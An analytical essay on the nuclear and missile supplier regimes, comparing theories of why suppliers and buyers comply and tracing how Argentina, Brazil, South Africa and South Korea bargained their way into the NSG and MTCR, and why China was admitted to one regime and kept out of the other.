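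Coerced compliance is easy to mistake for consent, partly because both sides may want it to look voluntary. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) draws on interviews and on records from the IAEA, the American government and apartheid South Africa. It argues that governments caught working on weapons give way more readily if they can deny breaking the rules. Nuclear equipment usually has a civilian use, so the denial is often plausible. A few of the states that appear to have chosen restraint therefore probably acted under heavy pressure.

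### What a supplier gives up by refusing

A supplier that refuses a sale loses the contract at once, while the benefit arrives slowly and every other country shares it. A simple repeated game, with invented numbers, can illustrate when refusing is still worthwhile.

Suppose a supplier would gain *g* from one forbidden sale. For as long as the regime lasts, the supplier also gets security worth *s* each year, because fewer states acquire the bomb. It discounts the future by *d*, a number between 0 and 1, so that it values next year's security at *d* times this year's, and the following year's at *d*². If it makes the sale, the other members abandon the rules and the regime ends for good. The supplier has this year's security either way. By selling, it would lose all the security of later years, which is worth

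*d·s* + *d*²*·s* + *d*³*·s* + … = *d·s*/(1−*d*)

so it refuses if *g* is at most *d·s*/(1−*d*).

Suppose the sale is worth as much as six years of security, so *g* = 6 and *s* = 1. The supplier then refuses if *d* is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. *d* can be read as the chance that the government deciding on the sale will still be in office a year later. On that reading, the government refuses only if it expects to serve at least seven years, counting the current one.

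| Situation | Net gain from the sale | Yearly security | Smallest *d* at which the supplier refuses | Expected years in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 7 |
| An outside seller halves the value of the regime | 6 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 13 |
| A sanction costs the seller 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 |

An outside seller does harm beyond the contracts it wins. If buyers can get half of what they want elsewhere, every member's restraint achieves less, and members that were content to refuse may reconsider. A sanction encourages restraint by making the sale less profitable. Paying the supplier 3 to refuse would have the same effect as fining it 3 for selling, and France asked for roughly that kind of payment over the South Korean plant.

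The NSG survived Russia's fuel shipment to India in 2001, so the harshest assumption, that a single sale destroys the regime, does not always hold. In trade, a country can answer a broken promise by raising tariffs against the offender alone. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, points out that such one-on-one retaliation does not work against proliferation. If Canada answered a French sale of reprocessing technology by selling some of its own, it would damage its own security too. Members therefore have good reason to overlook a breach, and suppliers know it. If suppliers expect the others to overlook half of all breaches, the expected loss from selling is halved and the threshold rises to 0.92, the same as with an outside seller.

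The game also assumes that each supplier believes its own sales matter. In the 1950s Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could all build reactors, and according to Gheorghe they had few qualms about exporting them because they expected the superpowers to deal with any spread of weapons. A supplier that thinks this way loses almost nothing by selling, however much it values the future. It will hold back only if someone threatens it, compensates it or keeps rival sellers out of the market, and the theories differ mainly over who can do this and when.

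### Great powers as regulators of the market

Gheorghe argues that the great powers discipline suppliers, since only they have the economic and military power to do so. The theory assumes that states want nuclear weapons mainly for security, that suppliers care most about market share, and that great powers want to stop the weapons from spreading.

Without discipline among suppliers, buyers have the upper hand. A buyer with ten possible suppliers can form 210 different groups of four to bid against one another. Even when it negotiates with only one seller, both sides know it could turn to others. Buyers use this advantage to get lower prices, better equipment and, most usefully for a weapons programme, looser inspections. In the late 1960s, Romania negotiated for power reactors with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Canada's terms were so generous that the director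 general of its reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?"

A supplier group removes this advantage if its members refuse to sell the same things and attach the same conditions to what they do sell. But the great powers can build such a group only if they agree on the rules and on what to do about rule-breakers. Gheorghe argues that agreement is harder when there are more great powers, because each can leave the work to others, and harder still if they are preparing to fight one another. A single dominant power does not need anyone else's agreement. Five predictions follow from this theory, and history up to 2014 offers evidence on three of them.

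| Great powers | Predicted control of the market | Predicted spread of weapons | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, intense rivalry | Very weak | Sharp rise | No case yet |
| Two, intense rivalry | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–74: seven new nuclear states |
| Several, mild rivalry | Limited | Moderate rise | No case yet |
| Two, mild rivalry | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–90: two new nuclear states |
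| One | Very strong | Plateau | 1991–2014: North Korea acquired weapons, South Africa gave them up |

To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after the NSG began. In the late 1970s, twelve states were seeking nuclear weapons, or were seeking or already had the means to build them quickly, and the number later declined. Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, extends the comparison to other countries. Its publisher's description contrasts China, India and Israel, which exploited competition among suppliers early in the Cold War, with Brazil and Iraq, which started later and faced a coordinated refusal from suppliers.

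The case studies support the theory less clearly than the totals do. South Korea gave in just as the NSG was adopting its first guidelines in January 1976, after months of American pressure on Seoul, Paris and Ottawa. Gheorghe argues that threats against a buyer fail while it can still find a willing seller, so the pressure on the sellers was decisive. That is persuasive, but the United States was pressing its own allies, and the Soviet Union played no part. Romania bought its hot cells from France two years after the guidelines were adopted and used them to extract plutonium in 1985. It dropped its ambitions only after Ceaușescu's overthrow in December 1989, which explains the change at least as well as a tighter market does.

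Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two other explanations for the same trends. Treaties and controls may have accumulated, from the NPT and the supplier groups to nuclear-weapon-free zones and a 2004 Security Council resolution obliging every state to have export controls. Or suppliers may have learned from experience. The United States promoted civilian nuclear technology enthusiastically in the 1950s, and exporters saw from India's 1974 test that such technology could help a state build a bomb. Under either explanation, the spread of nuclear weapons would have slowed after 1974 regardless of the number of great powers.

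The explanations make different predictions only if several great powers compete again, which Gheorghe thinks is now happening. In that case, Gheorghe's theory predicts a sharp rise in the spread of weapons, because countries such as Saudi Arabia could play American, Russian and Chinese sellers against one another. Early thought it would take ten to twenty years to find out whether this prediction is right.

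The conditions for the forecast seem to be in place. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes a looming three-way arms race that is eroding non-proliferation. Brennan (2025) writes in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* that the United States is losing its dominance of nuclear exports and, with it, its ability to shape the rules. In the game's terms, the sanction is shrinking while outside sellers gain ground. But these developments do not yet amount to the jump in enrichment sales and new nuclear states that Early said would settle the matter.

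### Coercing a few states while most comply

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, focus on why so many countries never tried to get the bomb, a question Gheorghe sets aside. In their game-theoretic model, the two descriptions scholars usually give of the NPT are each incomplete without the other. The first is that it was a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. The second is that it was a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else.

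Most states, they argue, would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one with many, and will renounce the weapons if others do. A few want the bomb regardless, and no bargain will satisfy them, so the superpowers must coerce them. Coercion takes so much effort that the superpowers can manage it only against a small number of states. To use invented numbers, suppose they can keep up pressure on six states at a time. If a hundred states comply willingly and four do not, the superpowers have capacity to spare. But if one of the four gets the bomb, its neighbours may want weapons too, and there could soon be more than six states to coerce. Willing compliance by most states thus keeps coercion manageable, and coercion of the few reassures the rest that their restraint will not leave them exposed.

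Both superpowers had to take part. If Washington had pressured its allies to forgo nuclear weapons while Moscow quietly helped its own allies acquire them, the Americans would have borne the burden and the Soviets would have gained the advantage. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other countries bear the consequences. Until well into the 1960s, each had seen advantages in letting selected clients acquire weapons. By Coe and Vaynman's account, both governments changed their minds after dealing with France and China, allies that became much harder to manage once they had the bomb.

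Coe and Vaynman looked for collusion in the records of the treaty's negotiation and in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They found that the superpowers worked together to press reluctant governments, and that neither offered help or protection to a state trying to go nuclear against the other's wishes.

Four scholars reviewed the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of the Cold War, doubted its account of why the superpowers began to cooperate. Nuti thought they did so because each could by then destroy the other and both wanted to settle the position of West Germany, and that France and China were secondary. Nuti also objected that dividing the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states leaves out the many in between, and that the superpowers were strict at some times and lenient at others, even towards the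 same country. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, asked how the article's account fitted with earlier cooperation, since the superpowers had set up the IAEA by 1957 and signed a partial test ban in 1963.

Both the Soviet Union and the United States were lenient towards some nuclear programmes. In Soviet records cited by Nuti, a Soviet diplomat said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was directed against West Germany, and that no serious international tension would follow even if India or Pakistan got nuclear weapons. When India tested its device in 1974, West Germany had already signed, and Moscow did not criticise the test. The United States put aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, said that the Americans still objected but would set the matter aside for now.

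The theory can explain some of this. If coercion is costly, governments will use it sparingly, especially against states whose help they need. Kaplow (2015) found that which non-proliferation agreements a state had joined significantly affected whether others took costly action when it sought weapons. Kaplow argues that memberships reveal how much a government cares about the rules, and so whether pressure is likely to change its behaviour. But the superpowers' collusion lapses whenever either has a more urgent concern, so it is looser than the word "collusion" suggests, and Nuti's criticism holds to that extent.

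The most serious doubt about the future is whether most states will keep complying willingly. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American research institute, sets out the view that nearly 200 states will go on supporting the nuclear order only if the few with weapons show respect for equity and move to eliminate them. If that is right, most states have complied in expectation of disarmament that the nuclear powers have not delivered. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference failed to agree on a final document after four drafts, and Iran's nuclear programme was a major cause. BASIC, a London think tank, takes the repeated failures as evidence that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separable. But refusing to agree to a document has few consequences for a government. Expelling inspectors or leaving the treaty would be much better evidence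 that majority support is breaking down.

A regime may also decline more slowly. Kaplow (2014) argues that an international institution can persist with low compliance while nobody tries to redesign it, and found that the non-proliferation regime's past record affected whether states complied later. Cheating in one period may therefore weaken compliance in the next, even if no state withdraws.

### A treaty for most, private deals for some, penalties for the rest

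Verdier explains in more detail who complies willingly and who does not. In this model the nuclear powers buy other states' renunciation of the bomb. They act as a single buyer, everyone knows what the weapons are worth to everyone else, and each state arms against one local rival. A state whose rival has disarmed could gain an advantage by arming, but it would have to pay for the weapons and suffer whatever penalty the nuclear powers impose on states that stay out of the treaty. It will join only if it receives at least

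reward = advantage over the rival − cost of the weapons − penalty for staying out

Countries with dangerous neighbours ask for a great deal in return for forgoing weapons, while those with peaceful borders ask for little or nothing. Rich countries ask for more than poor ones because they can more easily afford the weapons.

The nuclear powers can offer every state the same treaty or negotiate with each one separately. A treaty saves on negotiation but overpays states that would have settled for less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five states would need rewards of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 25 to renounce nuclear weapons, that each negotiation costs 3, and that each renunciation is worth 15 to the nuclear powers. A treaty that gives 3 to each of the first three states costs 12, including the negotiation, while three separate deals would cost 15. Raising the treaty's reward to 8 to include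 the fourth state would bring the total to 35, while keeping the treaty as it is and making a separate deal with that state would bring it to only 23. Winning over the fifth state would cost 28, almost twice what its renunciation is worth, so the nuclear powers leave it out. They also punish it, because the prospect of a penalty lowers the reward other states can demand.

Verdier finds the same sorting in the history of the NPT. Mexico, Peru and Senegal ratified quickly in return for little more than access to fuel and research reactors. Norway gave up the nuclear option when it joined NATO and came under American protection, whereas neutral Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972. South Korea was promised that American troops would stay, but it also faced the threats to its reactor funding. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside. The supplier groups penalise countries that refuse the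 treaty by making it hard for them to buy fuel and equipment. Verdier adds that the nuclear powers brought the other exporters into the NSG, and that many non-nuclear countries came to share the nuclear powers' interest in keeping the technology scarce.

In the model, heavier penalties for staying out bring in more reluctant states. These states have more to gain from cheating once inside, so the nuclear powers must also threaten heavier penalties for cheating.

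Verdier tested the theory on the timing of ratification in 157 countries, estimating how various conditions changed the rate at which states still outside the treaty joined it. A long-running rivalry with another state lowered the rate by 41 per cent, while a defence guarantee from a superpower raised it by 71 per cent. Wealth lowered it, as the formula implies. During 1977–91, when Verdier thinks the suppliers stopped cooperating, the rate was half what it was before and after.

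These results have weak points. Members of the Rio Pact, which ties the United States to Latin America, joined more slowly despite their guarantee, and none of the measures of danger or protection had a statistically significant effect until Verdier allowed for this. Verdier could not readily explain their slowness, but one possibility is that Latin American governments already had a regional treaty against nuclear weapons, signed in 1967. The figure for 1977–91 also cannot separate the effect of the suppliers' quarrels from that of other events in those years, and many of the most willing states had presumably joined by then.

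Verdier argued that defence guarantees are part of the regime, as private deals that supplement the treaty. This was a reply to scholars who had concluded that the regime mattered little, because defence guarantees predicted whether a state would seek weapons and the number of states that had ratified the treaty did not. Other critics argued that describing would-be nuclear states as "rogues" had antagonised developing countries and explained India's refusal to sign. Verdier answered that India, like only a handful of other states, demanded more than the nuclear powers could give. It asked for general disarmament, which would also have ended the guarantees that keep American allies from wanting the bomb, so meeting its demand could have lost more renunciations than it gained.

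That is a serious but rather cold reply to Jaswant Singh's appeal for equal security. It explains why the nuclear powers would not accept India's terms, but it does not show that those terms were unfair. A government that hears it will learn mainly that its exclusion was convenient for others.

### When staying out no longer preserves the old terms

In both Verdier's theory and Coe and Vaynman's, most states join because they are better off inside. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber, however, argues in *Ruling the World* that states may join an arrangement voluntarily and still end up worse off than before it existed. They join because a powerful group can go ahead without them, and once it does, the old situation is no longer available. Gruber calls the group's ability to proceed without others "go-it-alone power".

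Suppose a government rates an open nuclear market at 5, membership of a restrictive regime at 3, and exclusion from that regime at 1. If it could keep the market open by refusing to join, it would refuse. If the main suppliers will close the market whatever it does, it joins, and an observer who sees only the signature may think it prefers the regime to an open market. This is better described as acquiescence than coercion, because nobody has threatened the government in particular. Ceaușescu's explanation matches this account almost exactly.

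The suppliers did something similar to buyers outside the NPT. The treaty originally let exporters sell to such states as long as inspectors covered the plant or material involved. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, which had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, closed this loophole by demanding inspection of the buyer's whole programme. Although the treaty's text had not changed, staying outside it no longer helped a government to buy fuel without full inspection.

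Until 1995 the treaty had a limited term, and countries without nuclear weapons could hope to bargain over its renewal. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how American diplomats outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states to make that year's extension indefinite and unconditional. After that, a dissatisfied state could comply or leave, but it could no longer hold out for better terms at renewal.

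Gruber's main cases were European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement, where leaving a large market is costly for a small neighbour. In the review essay *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber's insight into why states join institutions even when concern for the balance of power should keep them away, but rejected his explanation for why institutions have grown in number and strength.

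This argument applies to supplier regimes only when the group can do without the state it leaves out. In 1974 the United States could not do without France, which had reprocessing plants to sell, so it accepted French conditions. Buyers and minor suppliers had no such leverage. A group's ability to act without a state depends on how much of the market its members control, and it declines as new sellers appear.

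### Where the theories disagree

Gheorghe and Verdier give opposite accounts of the NSG from the late 1970s to 1990. Gheorghe describes a highly effective cartel that the superpowers ran together despite their other disputes, while Verdier describes a cartel that broke up. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build fuel plants, and the members did not revise their list of controlled goods for thirteen years.

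Both accounts can be partly right, because they rest on different evidence. Gheorghe counts sales of complete facilities and leaves out trade in components. The ban on selling whole enrichment and reprocessing plants held, and such sales did become rare. But in the 1980s Iraq was buying components and industrial equipment, a trade that escaped the ban and that this count would miss.

Gheorghe's theory also treats all of 1975–90 as a time of mild rivalry, which is a difficulty because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan began a tense period in the middle of it. Verdier reports that the Americans then became more lenient towards nuclear exports to India and Pakistan, and that the Reagan administration kept up full military aid to Pakistan until 1990. This supports Gheorghe's claim that rivalry weakens enforcement, but counts against the theory's division into periods.

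The theories also differ on what happens when there is one great power or three. Gheorghe expects a single power to be the best enforcer. Coe and Vaynman wrote about two superpowers, and the political scientist Julia Macdonald, another of the article's reviewers, asked whether one country could continue to carry the burden alone, and whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. With three powers, Gheorghe expects the suppliers' discipline to fail. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests a better outcome is possible, since rivals can still cooperate if each fears new nuclear states more than it values having armed clients. The Quincy Institute similarly argues that cooperation would suit the interests of the United States, Russia and China. China's conduct as a supplier will probably be the best test of these views.

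The theories differ on whose consent the regimes need. Gheorghe's requires only the suppliers' cooperation, some of it under pressure. Coe and Vaynman's also requires most buyers to comply willingly. In Verdier's, the nuclear powers can do without the consent of the few states that demand too much in return, provided they keep punishing them. But in September 2008, soon after Verdier's article appeared that summer, the NSG's members eased India's punishment by granting it a waiver.

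## How former targets became members

Other targets of the supplier regimes won better terms before India did. By 2001 Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea were full members of both regimes, though all four had once worked on nuclear weapons or on missiles that could carry them. Each had bargained for its membership, and the terms differed considerably.

### From seven members to 48 and 35

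The nuclear group had grown from seven founders to fifteen members by 1978, when its guidelines appeared. Twelve more governments joined between February 1978 and August 1990, according to entry dates published by the IAEA, although the group held no full meetings in that period. All were European except Australia, and they joined by writing to the agency to accept the guidelines. The group had 27 members at the end of 1991 and reached 48 in 2013. The missile regime grew faster at first, from seven members in 1987 to 25 by the end of 1993, mostly by adding Western European states. It had 32 members by 1998 and has added only three since.

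Most of these entrants had never worried anyone. The table lists the more consequential cases.

| State | Joined the NSG | Joined the MTCR | Why suppliers had worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | April 1994 | November 1993 | Condor II missile, developed with Egypt and Iraq |
| Brazil | April 1996 | October 1995 | Secret nuclear programme; missiles derived from space rockets |
| South Africa | March 1995 | 1995 | Built nuclear weapons, then gave them up |
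| South Korea | October 1995 | March 2001 | Sought a reprocessing plant; tested a ballistic missile in 1978 |
| Russia | Founder, as the Soviet Union | 1995 | Missile exports |
| Ukraine | April 1996 | 1998 | Large missile industry |
| China | May 2004 | Not a member | Missile sales to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan |
| India | Not a member | 2016 | Nuclear test of 1974 |

### What a candidate had to do

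The nuclear group settled its admission procedure at Lucerne in 1993. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the members must agree unanimously to invite a state, which must then accept both sets of guidelines in full. Members consider whether the candidate can supply listed goods or has them pass through its ports, whether its export controls have the force of law, and whether it supports non-proliferation generally. They also consider whether it belongs to the NPT or to one of several regional treaties against nuclear weapons. The regional option mattered because Argentina and Brazil entered the group before they joined the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In its own account of how it admits members, the group describes all these points as "factors", so members can weigh them as they like.

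The missile regime was less open about its standards for admission. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, reports that members decided whom to admit case by case and in confidence, considering a state's export controls, its past conduct and what it could contribute. Every member had a veto, but support from an influential member helped, and the United States was the most influential.

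A candidate began bargaining long before any vote. It would stop the worrying programme or convert it to civilian use, announce that it would follow the guidelines, and pass an export-control law. American officials or a delegation from the regime would visit to check. If they were satisfied, the United States would sponsor the application and the members would vote.

The candidate hoped to receive technology in return. Membership did not guarantee this, since the United States still required assurances about the final use of missile-related goods from every country except Canada. Other governments were more willing to trust fellow members. Even if a state gained no new technology, joining offered protection from American sanctions. Under a 1990 law, the United States penalised transfers of controlled missile goods between states outside the regime, and it had used the law six times by early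 1994.

### Argentina and the Condor II

Argentina's air force began planning the Condor II in the late 1970s and pursued it seriously after Argentina lost the Falklands war in 1982. German and Italian companies supplied equipment, and Egypt and Iraq were partners. *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) put the missile's intended range at 600 miles (about 965 kilometres) and its payload at up to 1,000 pounds (about 454 kilograms). By giving up some of that range, it could have carried enough extra weight to pass the missile regime's threshold.

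Carlos Menem became president in 1989. In 1991 his government moved the project to a new civilian space agency and announced that it was shutting the factory at Falda del Carmen, near Córdoba. A chronology published by NTI (2010) shows that getting rid of the missile took another two years. In April 1992 Argentina issued a decree controlling sensitive exports, and a delegation from the regime came to inspect its arrangements. The members approved of the decree but did not yet admit Argentina. That August, fourteen of the missile's first stages were still in storage, and American officials could not account for some French-supplied guidance systems.

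The exchange took place in early 1993. In January a ship carried fourteen engines and other parts to Spain, from which they were to be sent to the United States and destroyed. On 13 February the United States signed a memorandum allowing Argentina to buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aeronautical guidance systems. On 3 March it backed Argentina's application to the regime. But Argentine air force officers who opposed the deal still held some components, including two electronic guidance systems and three computers, and the Argentine government did not get them from the officers until September. Argentina became a member in November.

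The deal was unpopular in Argentina. Opposition deputies wanted to join the regime but objected to destroying the plant that made solid rocket fuel, and proposed putting it under international inspection instead. In September the government still kept a fuel mixer, a grinder and an X-ray machine that American officials wanted, in case it could convert them to civilian use. But the defence minister, Oscar Camilión, declared the dismantling "all finished" and said that Argentina would soon need extensive technical cooperation from abroad.

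The Condor had never flown, and one senior air force officer said the money ran out before it was completed. Menem therefore traded away something less valuable than a working missile. Even so, Argentina surrendered hardware under foreign supervision, which Brazil avoided.

### Brazil and its space launcher

From the 1960s, Brazil developed the Sonda series of research rockets with American help. In 1979 it started work on a satellite launcher, the VLS, based on the same technology. The chief of the armed forces' staff chaired the commission in charge, and in the 1980s two Brazilian companies also began deriving ballistic missiles from the Sonda. Bowen (1996), in *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR*, describes how the United States then persuaded its partners to stop supplying the launcher. The European company Arianespace offered Brazil rocket engines and the ability to make them to help win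 a contract to launch two Brazilian satellites, but the United States talked the French government out of approving the offer. By the early 1990s work on the VLS had almost stopped, mainly because Brazil lacked a guidance system.

Reginald Bartholomew, an American under secretary of state, went to Brasília in May 1992 to discuss what Brazil would have to do. A week later, a confidential cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) described the space programme as possibly the most delicate issue. The ministry plainly regarded the new understanding as a trade, three years before Brazil joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. It wanted "specific benefits" and accepted that Brazil would first have to ratify its inspection agreement with the IAEA and pass a law on sensitive exports. Washington suggested recording the arrangements, and the "compensations", in an exchange of letters.

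Brazil created a civilian space agency in February 1994 and announced that it would follow the missile guidelines. Its Senate passed the export-control law on 5 October 1995, and the regime's members admitted Brazil six days later. They required Brazil to have ended its SS series of ballistic missiles but let it keep the VLS. Earlier that year the Clinton administration had found that Russia had transferred missile technology to Brazil, which should have brought sanctions under American law, but the administration waived them to encourage Brazil to join.

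The VLS, like any rocket able to put a satellite into orbit, could also carry a warhead. By letting Brazil keep it, the members accepted that a change of ownership and purpose could make up for the rocket's capability. In 1997, as Brazil prepared its first launch, Argentina's former president Raúl Alfonsín called the destruction of his own country's Condor a useless and "anti-Argentine" gesture. Andrés Cisneros, Argentina's deputy foreign minister, replied that Brazil had its own launcher because it had gone about things properly, whereas the Condor had been a clandestine operation. That is only partly fair, since soldiers had run Brazil's programme too, but Brazil had begun with a public plan to launch satellites.

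### South Africa and South Korea

South Africa gave up the most. Before either regime admitted it, it had dismantled the nuclear weapons it had built and joined the NPT. It also gave up its long-range rocket programme. According to Ozga, it expressed support for the missile guidelines only after the regime's members had begun to scrutinise or punish its conduct. It then adopted controls based on the guidelines and declared that it was following them. Stewart found in the British archives that South Africa agreed to both sets of guidelines when it applied to the nuclear group. It joined that group in March 1995. South Africa and Russia both attended their first plenary of the missile regime that October, according to the MTCR (1995).

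In 1975 the suppliers decided that Australia's uranium was not reason enough to invite it, because they would then have had to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. By 1995 apartheid had ended and South Africa wanted normal relations with the states that had isolated it, which was probably a greater inducement to join than any particular technology.

South Korea joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group without difficulty in October 1995, having long before abandoned reprocessing and joined the NPT. Joining the missile regime took longer. A bilateral agreement with the United States had for years limited the range of South Korea's own missiles, and Seoul wanted the limit raised. On 17 January 2001, after five years of talks, South Korea announced that it would extend the range to 300 kilometres. On the same day Washington said it would support South Korea's membership of the missile regime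 (*South Korea Joins MTCR*, Arms Control Today, 2001), and the members voted it in unanimously on 26 March. South Korea thus entered with permission to build longer-range missiles than before. Alberque and Wright note in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2021) that it later obtained further exemptions, and that the United States lifted the remaining limits in 2021.

| | Gave up | Kept | Received |
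|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Condor II engines, airframes and guidance systems | Freedom to build civilian rockets | American computers, nuclear technology and sponsorship |
| Brazil | SS series of missiles; military control of its space programme | The VLS launcher | Waived sanctions; better access to launcher technology |
| South Africa | Nuclear weapons and long-range rockets | Civilian nuclear industry | Trade and an end to isolation |
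| South Korea | Reprocessing, well before it joined | Its missile programme | A longer permitted range |

Among the formerly communist states, Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic also destroyed old Soviet-made missiles, partly to join the missile regime. Russia and Ukraine did not disarm. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu recounts in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* that Russia asked for a say in the rules and more trade with other members, while Ukraine reserved the right to keep producing missiles. American policy was that newcomers should give up missiles above the regime's threshold, but Washington accepted Ukraine anyway.

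The terms of admission seem to have depended mainly on how much damage a candidate could do from outside, which fits Gruber's argument about go-it-alone power. Russia and Ukraine could have sold complete missiles to anyone, so they had the stronger bargaining position. Argentina had an unfinished missile and was short of money. Brazil was in between, with useful rockets, a profitable arms industry and a launch site near the equator that attracted American aerospace companies. South Africa is the exception, having given up its most valuable bargaining chip before it applied.

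### China's two outcomes

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 27 May 2004. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it was exempt from full-scope safeguards, but it now had to require them of buyers without that status. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2010) says in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* that China then rewrote its two sets of nuclear export regulations to require full-scope safeguards and added a catch-all rule. Membership therefore changed Chinese law, but China kept building reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept such safeguards, arguing that an older agreement covered them.

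The missile regime kept China out. China promised in 1992 to follow the missile guidelines, but it did not accept the broader version the members adopted the next year. It had sold ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988 and was supplying Pakistan in the early 1990s, and the United States repeatedly imposed sanctions. Sidhu suggests that after admitting Russia and then quarrelling with it over its exports, the members did not want a partner likely to be even more difficult.

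The two regimes probably treated China differently more because of its exports than its arsenal. By 2004 its nuclear trade, except with Pakistan, was close enough to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules that China could comply by revising its regulations. Its missile exports had been a problem for the Missile Technology Control Regime for years, and admitting China would have required members to share intelligence about missile buyers with a government that had sold to some of them. China still affects the regime from outside, because it can sell what members refuse to sell and has no obligation to consult them first.

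### Rules that reach non-members

A state that follows a regime's guidelines without joining is called an adherent. For the nuclear group, a government becomes one by writing to the head of the IAEA. Israel did so in 2004, India and Pakistan nine days apart in May 2016, and Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates later. By adhering, Israel and Pakistan promised to apply to their own exports the same full-scope rule that stops members from selling them reactors. Adherents get no vote and no right to buy, and the group does not check whether they comply. Adherence counts in a state's favour if it applies for membership, which may explain the timing of the Indian and Pakistani letters, since both governments were seeking membership. Neither has obtained it.

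Adherence to the missile regime is less uniform. Ozga found that each member decided in its own way which states counted as adherents, and that the United States recognised a state only after a bilateral agreement. That recognition determined whether US sanctions law applied. Alberque and Wright list Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as recognised adherents, and China and Israel as only self-declared.

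Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has also legally required every state to adopt and enforce controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. The resolution binds all UN members, though only the fifteen on the council voted on it. It does not require any state to join a supplier regime or use a particular control list.

Governments still needed a list of goods to control. To comply, a country with a busy container port but no nuclear industry has to tell an ordinary pump from one made for an enrichment plant, even if its customs service employs no centrifuge engineers. It could spend years writing technical specifications, or it could copy those that 48 governments already maintain and publish for free. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) promotes its lists as a "global good" for this purpose. According to Tropepi, many states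 have harmonised their controls with these lists, and in 2025 the group held a seminar in South Africa for African governments that were using its guidelines or considering doing so. The missile regime's list has also spread, because the Security Council has drawn on it for sanctions resolutions.

Copying the list saves governments money and makes it harder for smugglers to exploit differences between national laws. It also widens the inequality in rule-making that excluded states complain about. If the members add an item, a government that follows the list has to change its law or fall behind, without having had a vote on the change. Many governments have evidently decided to tolerate this, though they have acquiesced more than consented.

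### Persuaded, bought or self-interested?

Only former targets have chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2022: Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and now Argentina again. This matters less than it may seem, because the chair coordinates the group's work and speaks for it abroad but cannot overrule a member. Governments volunteer for the role, and the members choose the chair by consensus. Argentina first held it in 1996–97, only two years after joining, and South Korea, Brazil and South Africa had all held it by 2008. By serving, these governments show that they are willing to defend the rules in public. In 2024, under Brazil's chairmanship, the members finished a five-year review of their arrangements for enrichment technology and decided not to change them.

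The timing gives some support to the idea that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined because they were persuaded that the rules were right, but they may have had other reasons. Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian government in the 1980s and were ending their rivalry, and South Africa was dismantling apartheid. Bowen adds that Brazil hoped for a permanent seat on the Security Council and wanted to look responsible. A government can stop needing missiles, or want approval, without thinking the rules fair. Brazil's later conduct suggests that it did not think them fair, since it refused the Additional Protocol and for years after 2002 declined to sign the Hague Code on ballistic missiles.

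The evidence that they joined in exchange for benefits is more direct. Brazil's diplomats wrote of benefits and compensations, and Argentina got its technology memorandum weeks after its first large shipment of missile parts. Such deals also fitted Argentina's foreign policy doctrine at the time, "peripheral realism". Blinder (2015), in *Hacia una política espacial en la Argentina*, describes it as the view that a poor and vulnerable country should confront the great powers only when the material welfare of its people is at stake, a condition that a missile did not meet. Blinder also describes how an institute under the defence ministry launched new solid-fuel rockets in 2009 and 2010 without telling the foreign ministry in advance. The institute's director called them dual-use. Argentina broke no rule of the missile regime by building them, since the regime limits only exports, but it was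 clearly still interested in such rockets after the deal.

The third explanation, that these states had become exporters with an interest in the rules, accounts better for Argentina chairing the nuclear group in 2026 than an inducement offered in 1993 does. A member can help write the conditions its own companies will face and block those it dislikes, as Argentina and Brazil could in 2011 when the group was settling its rules on enrichment sales. It also benefits when rival suppliers have to demand the same inspections that it does. The explanation fits the missile regime less well, because to join, Brazil had to abandon missiles that its companies might have sold. The states' interest in the rules also seems to have grown after they joined. The four governments probably joined because circumstances at home had made their programmes expendable and the suppliers offered something in return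 for giving them up, and stayed because they valued a say in the rules.

### Did growth make agreement harder?

Sidhu argues that enlarging the missile regime lowered its entry standards and made consensus on sensitive questions increasingly difficult. A simple calculation supports the point about consensus. If, for illustration, each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, a group of seven would agree 87 per cent of the time, a group of 35 would agree 49 per cent of the time, and a group of 48 would agree 38 per cent of the time.

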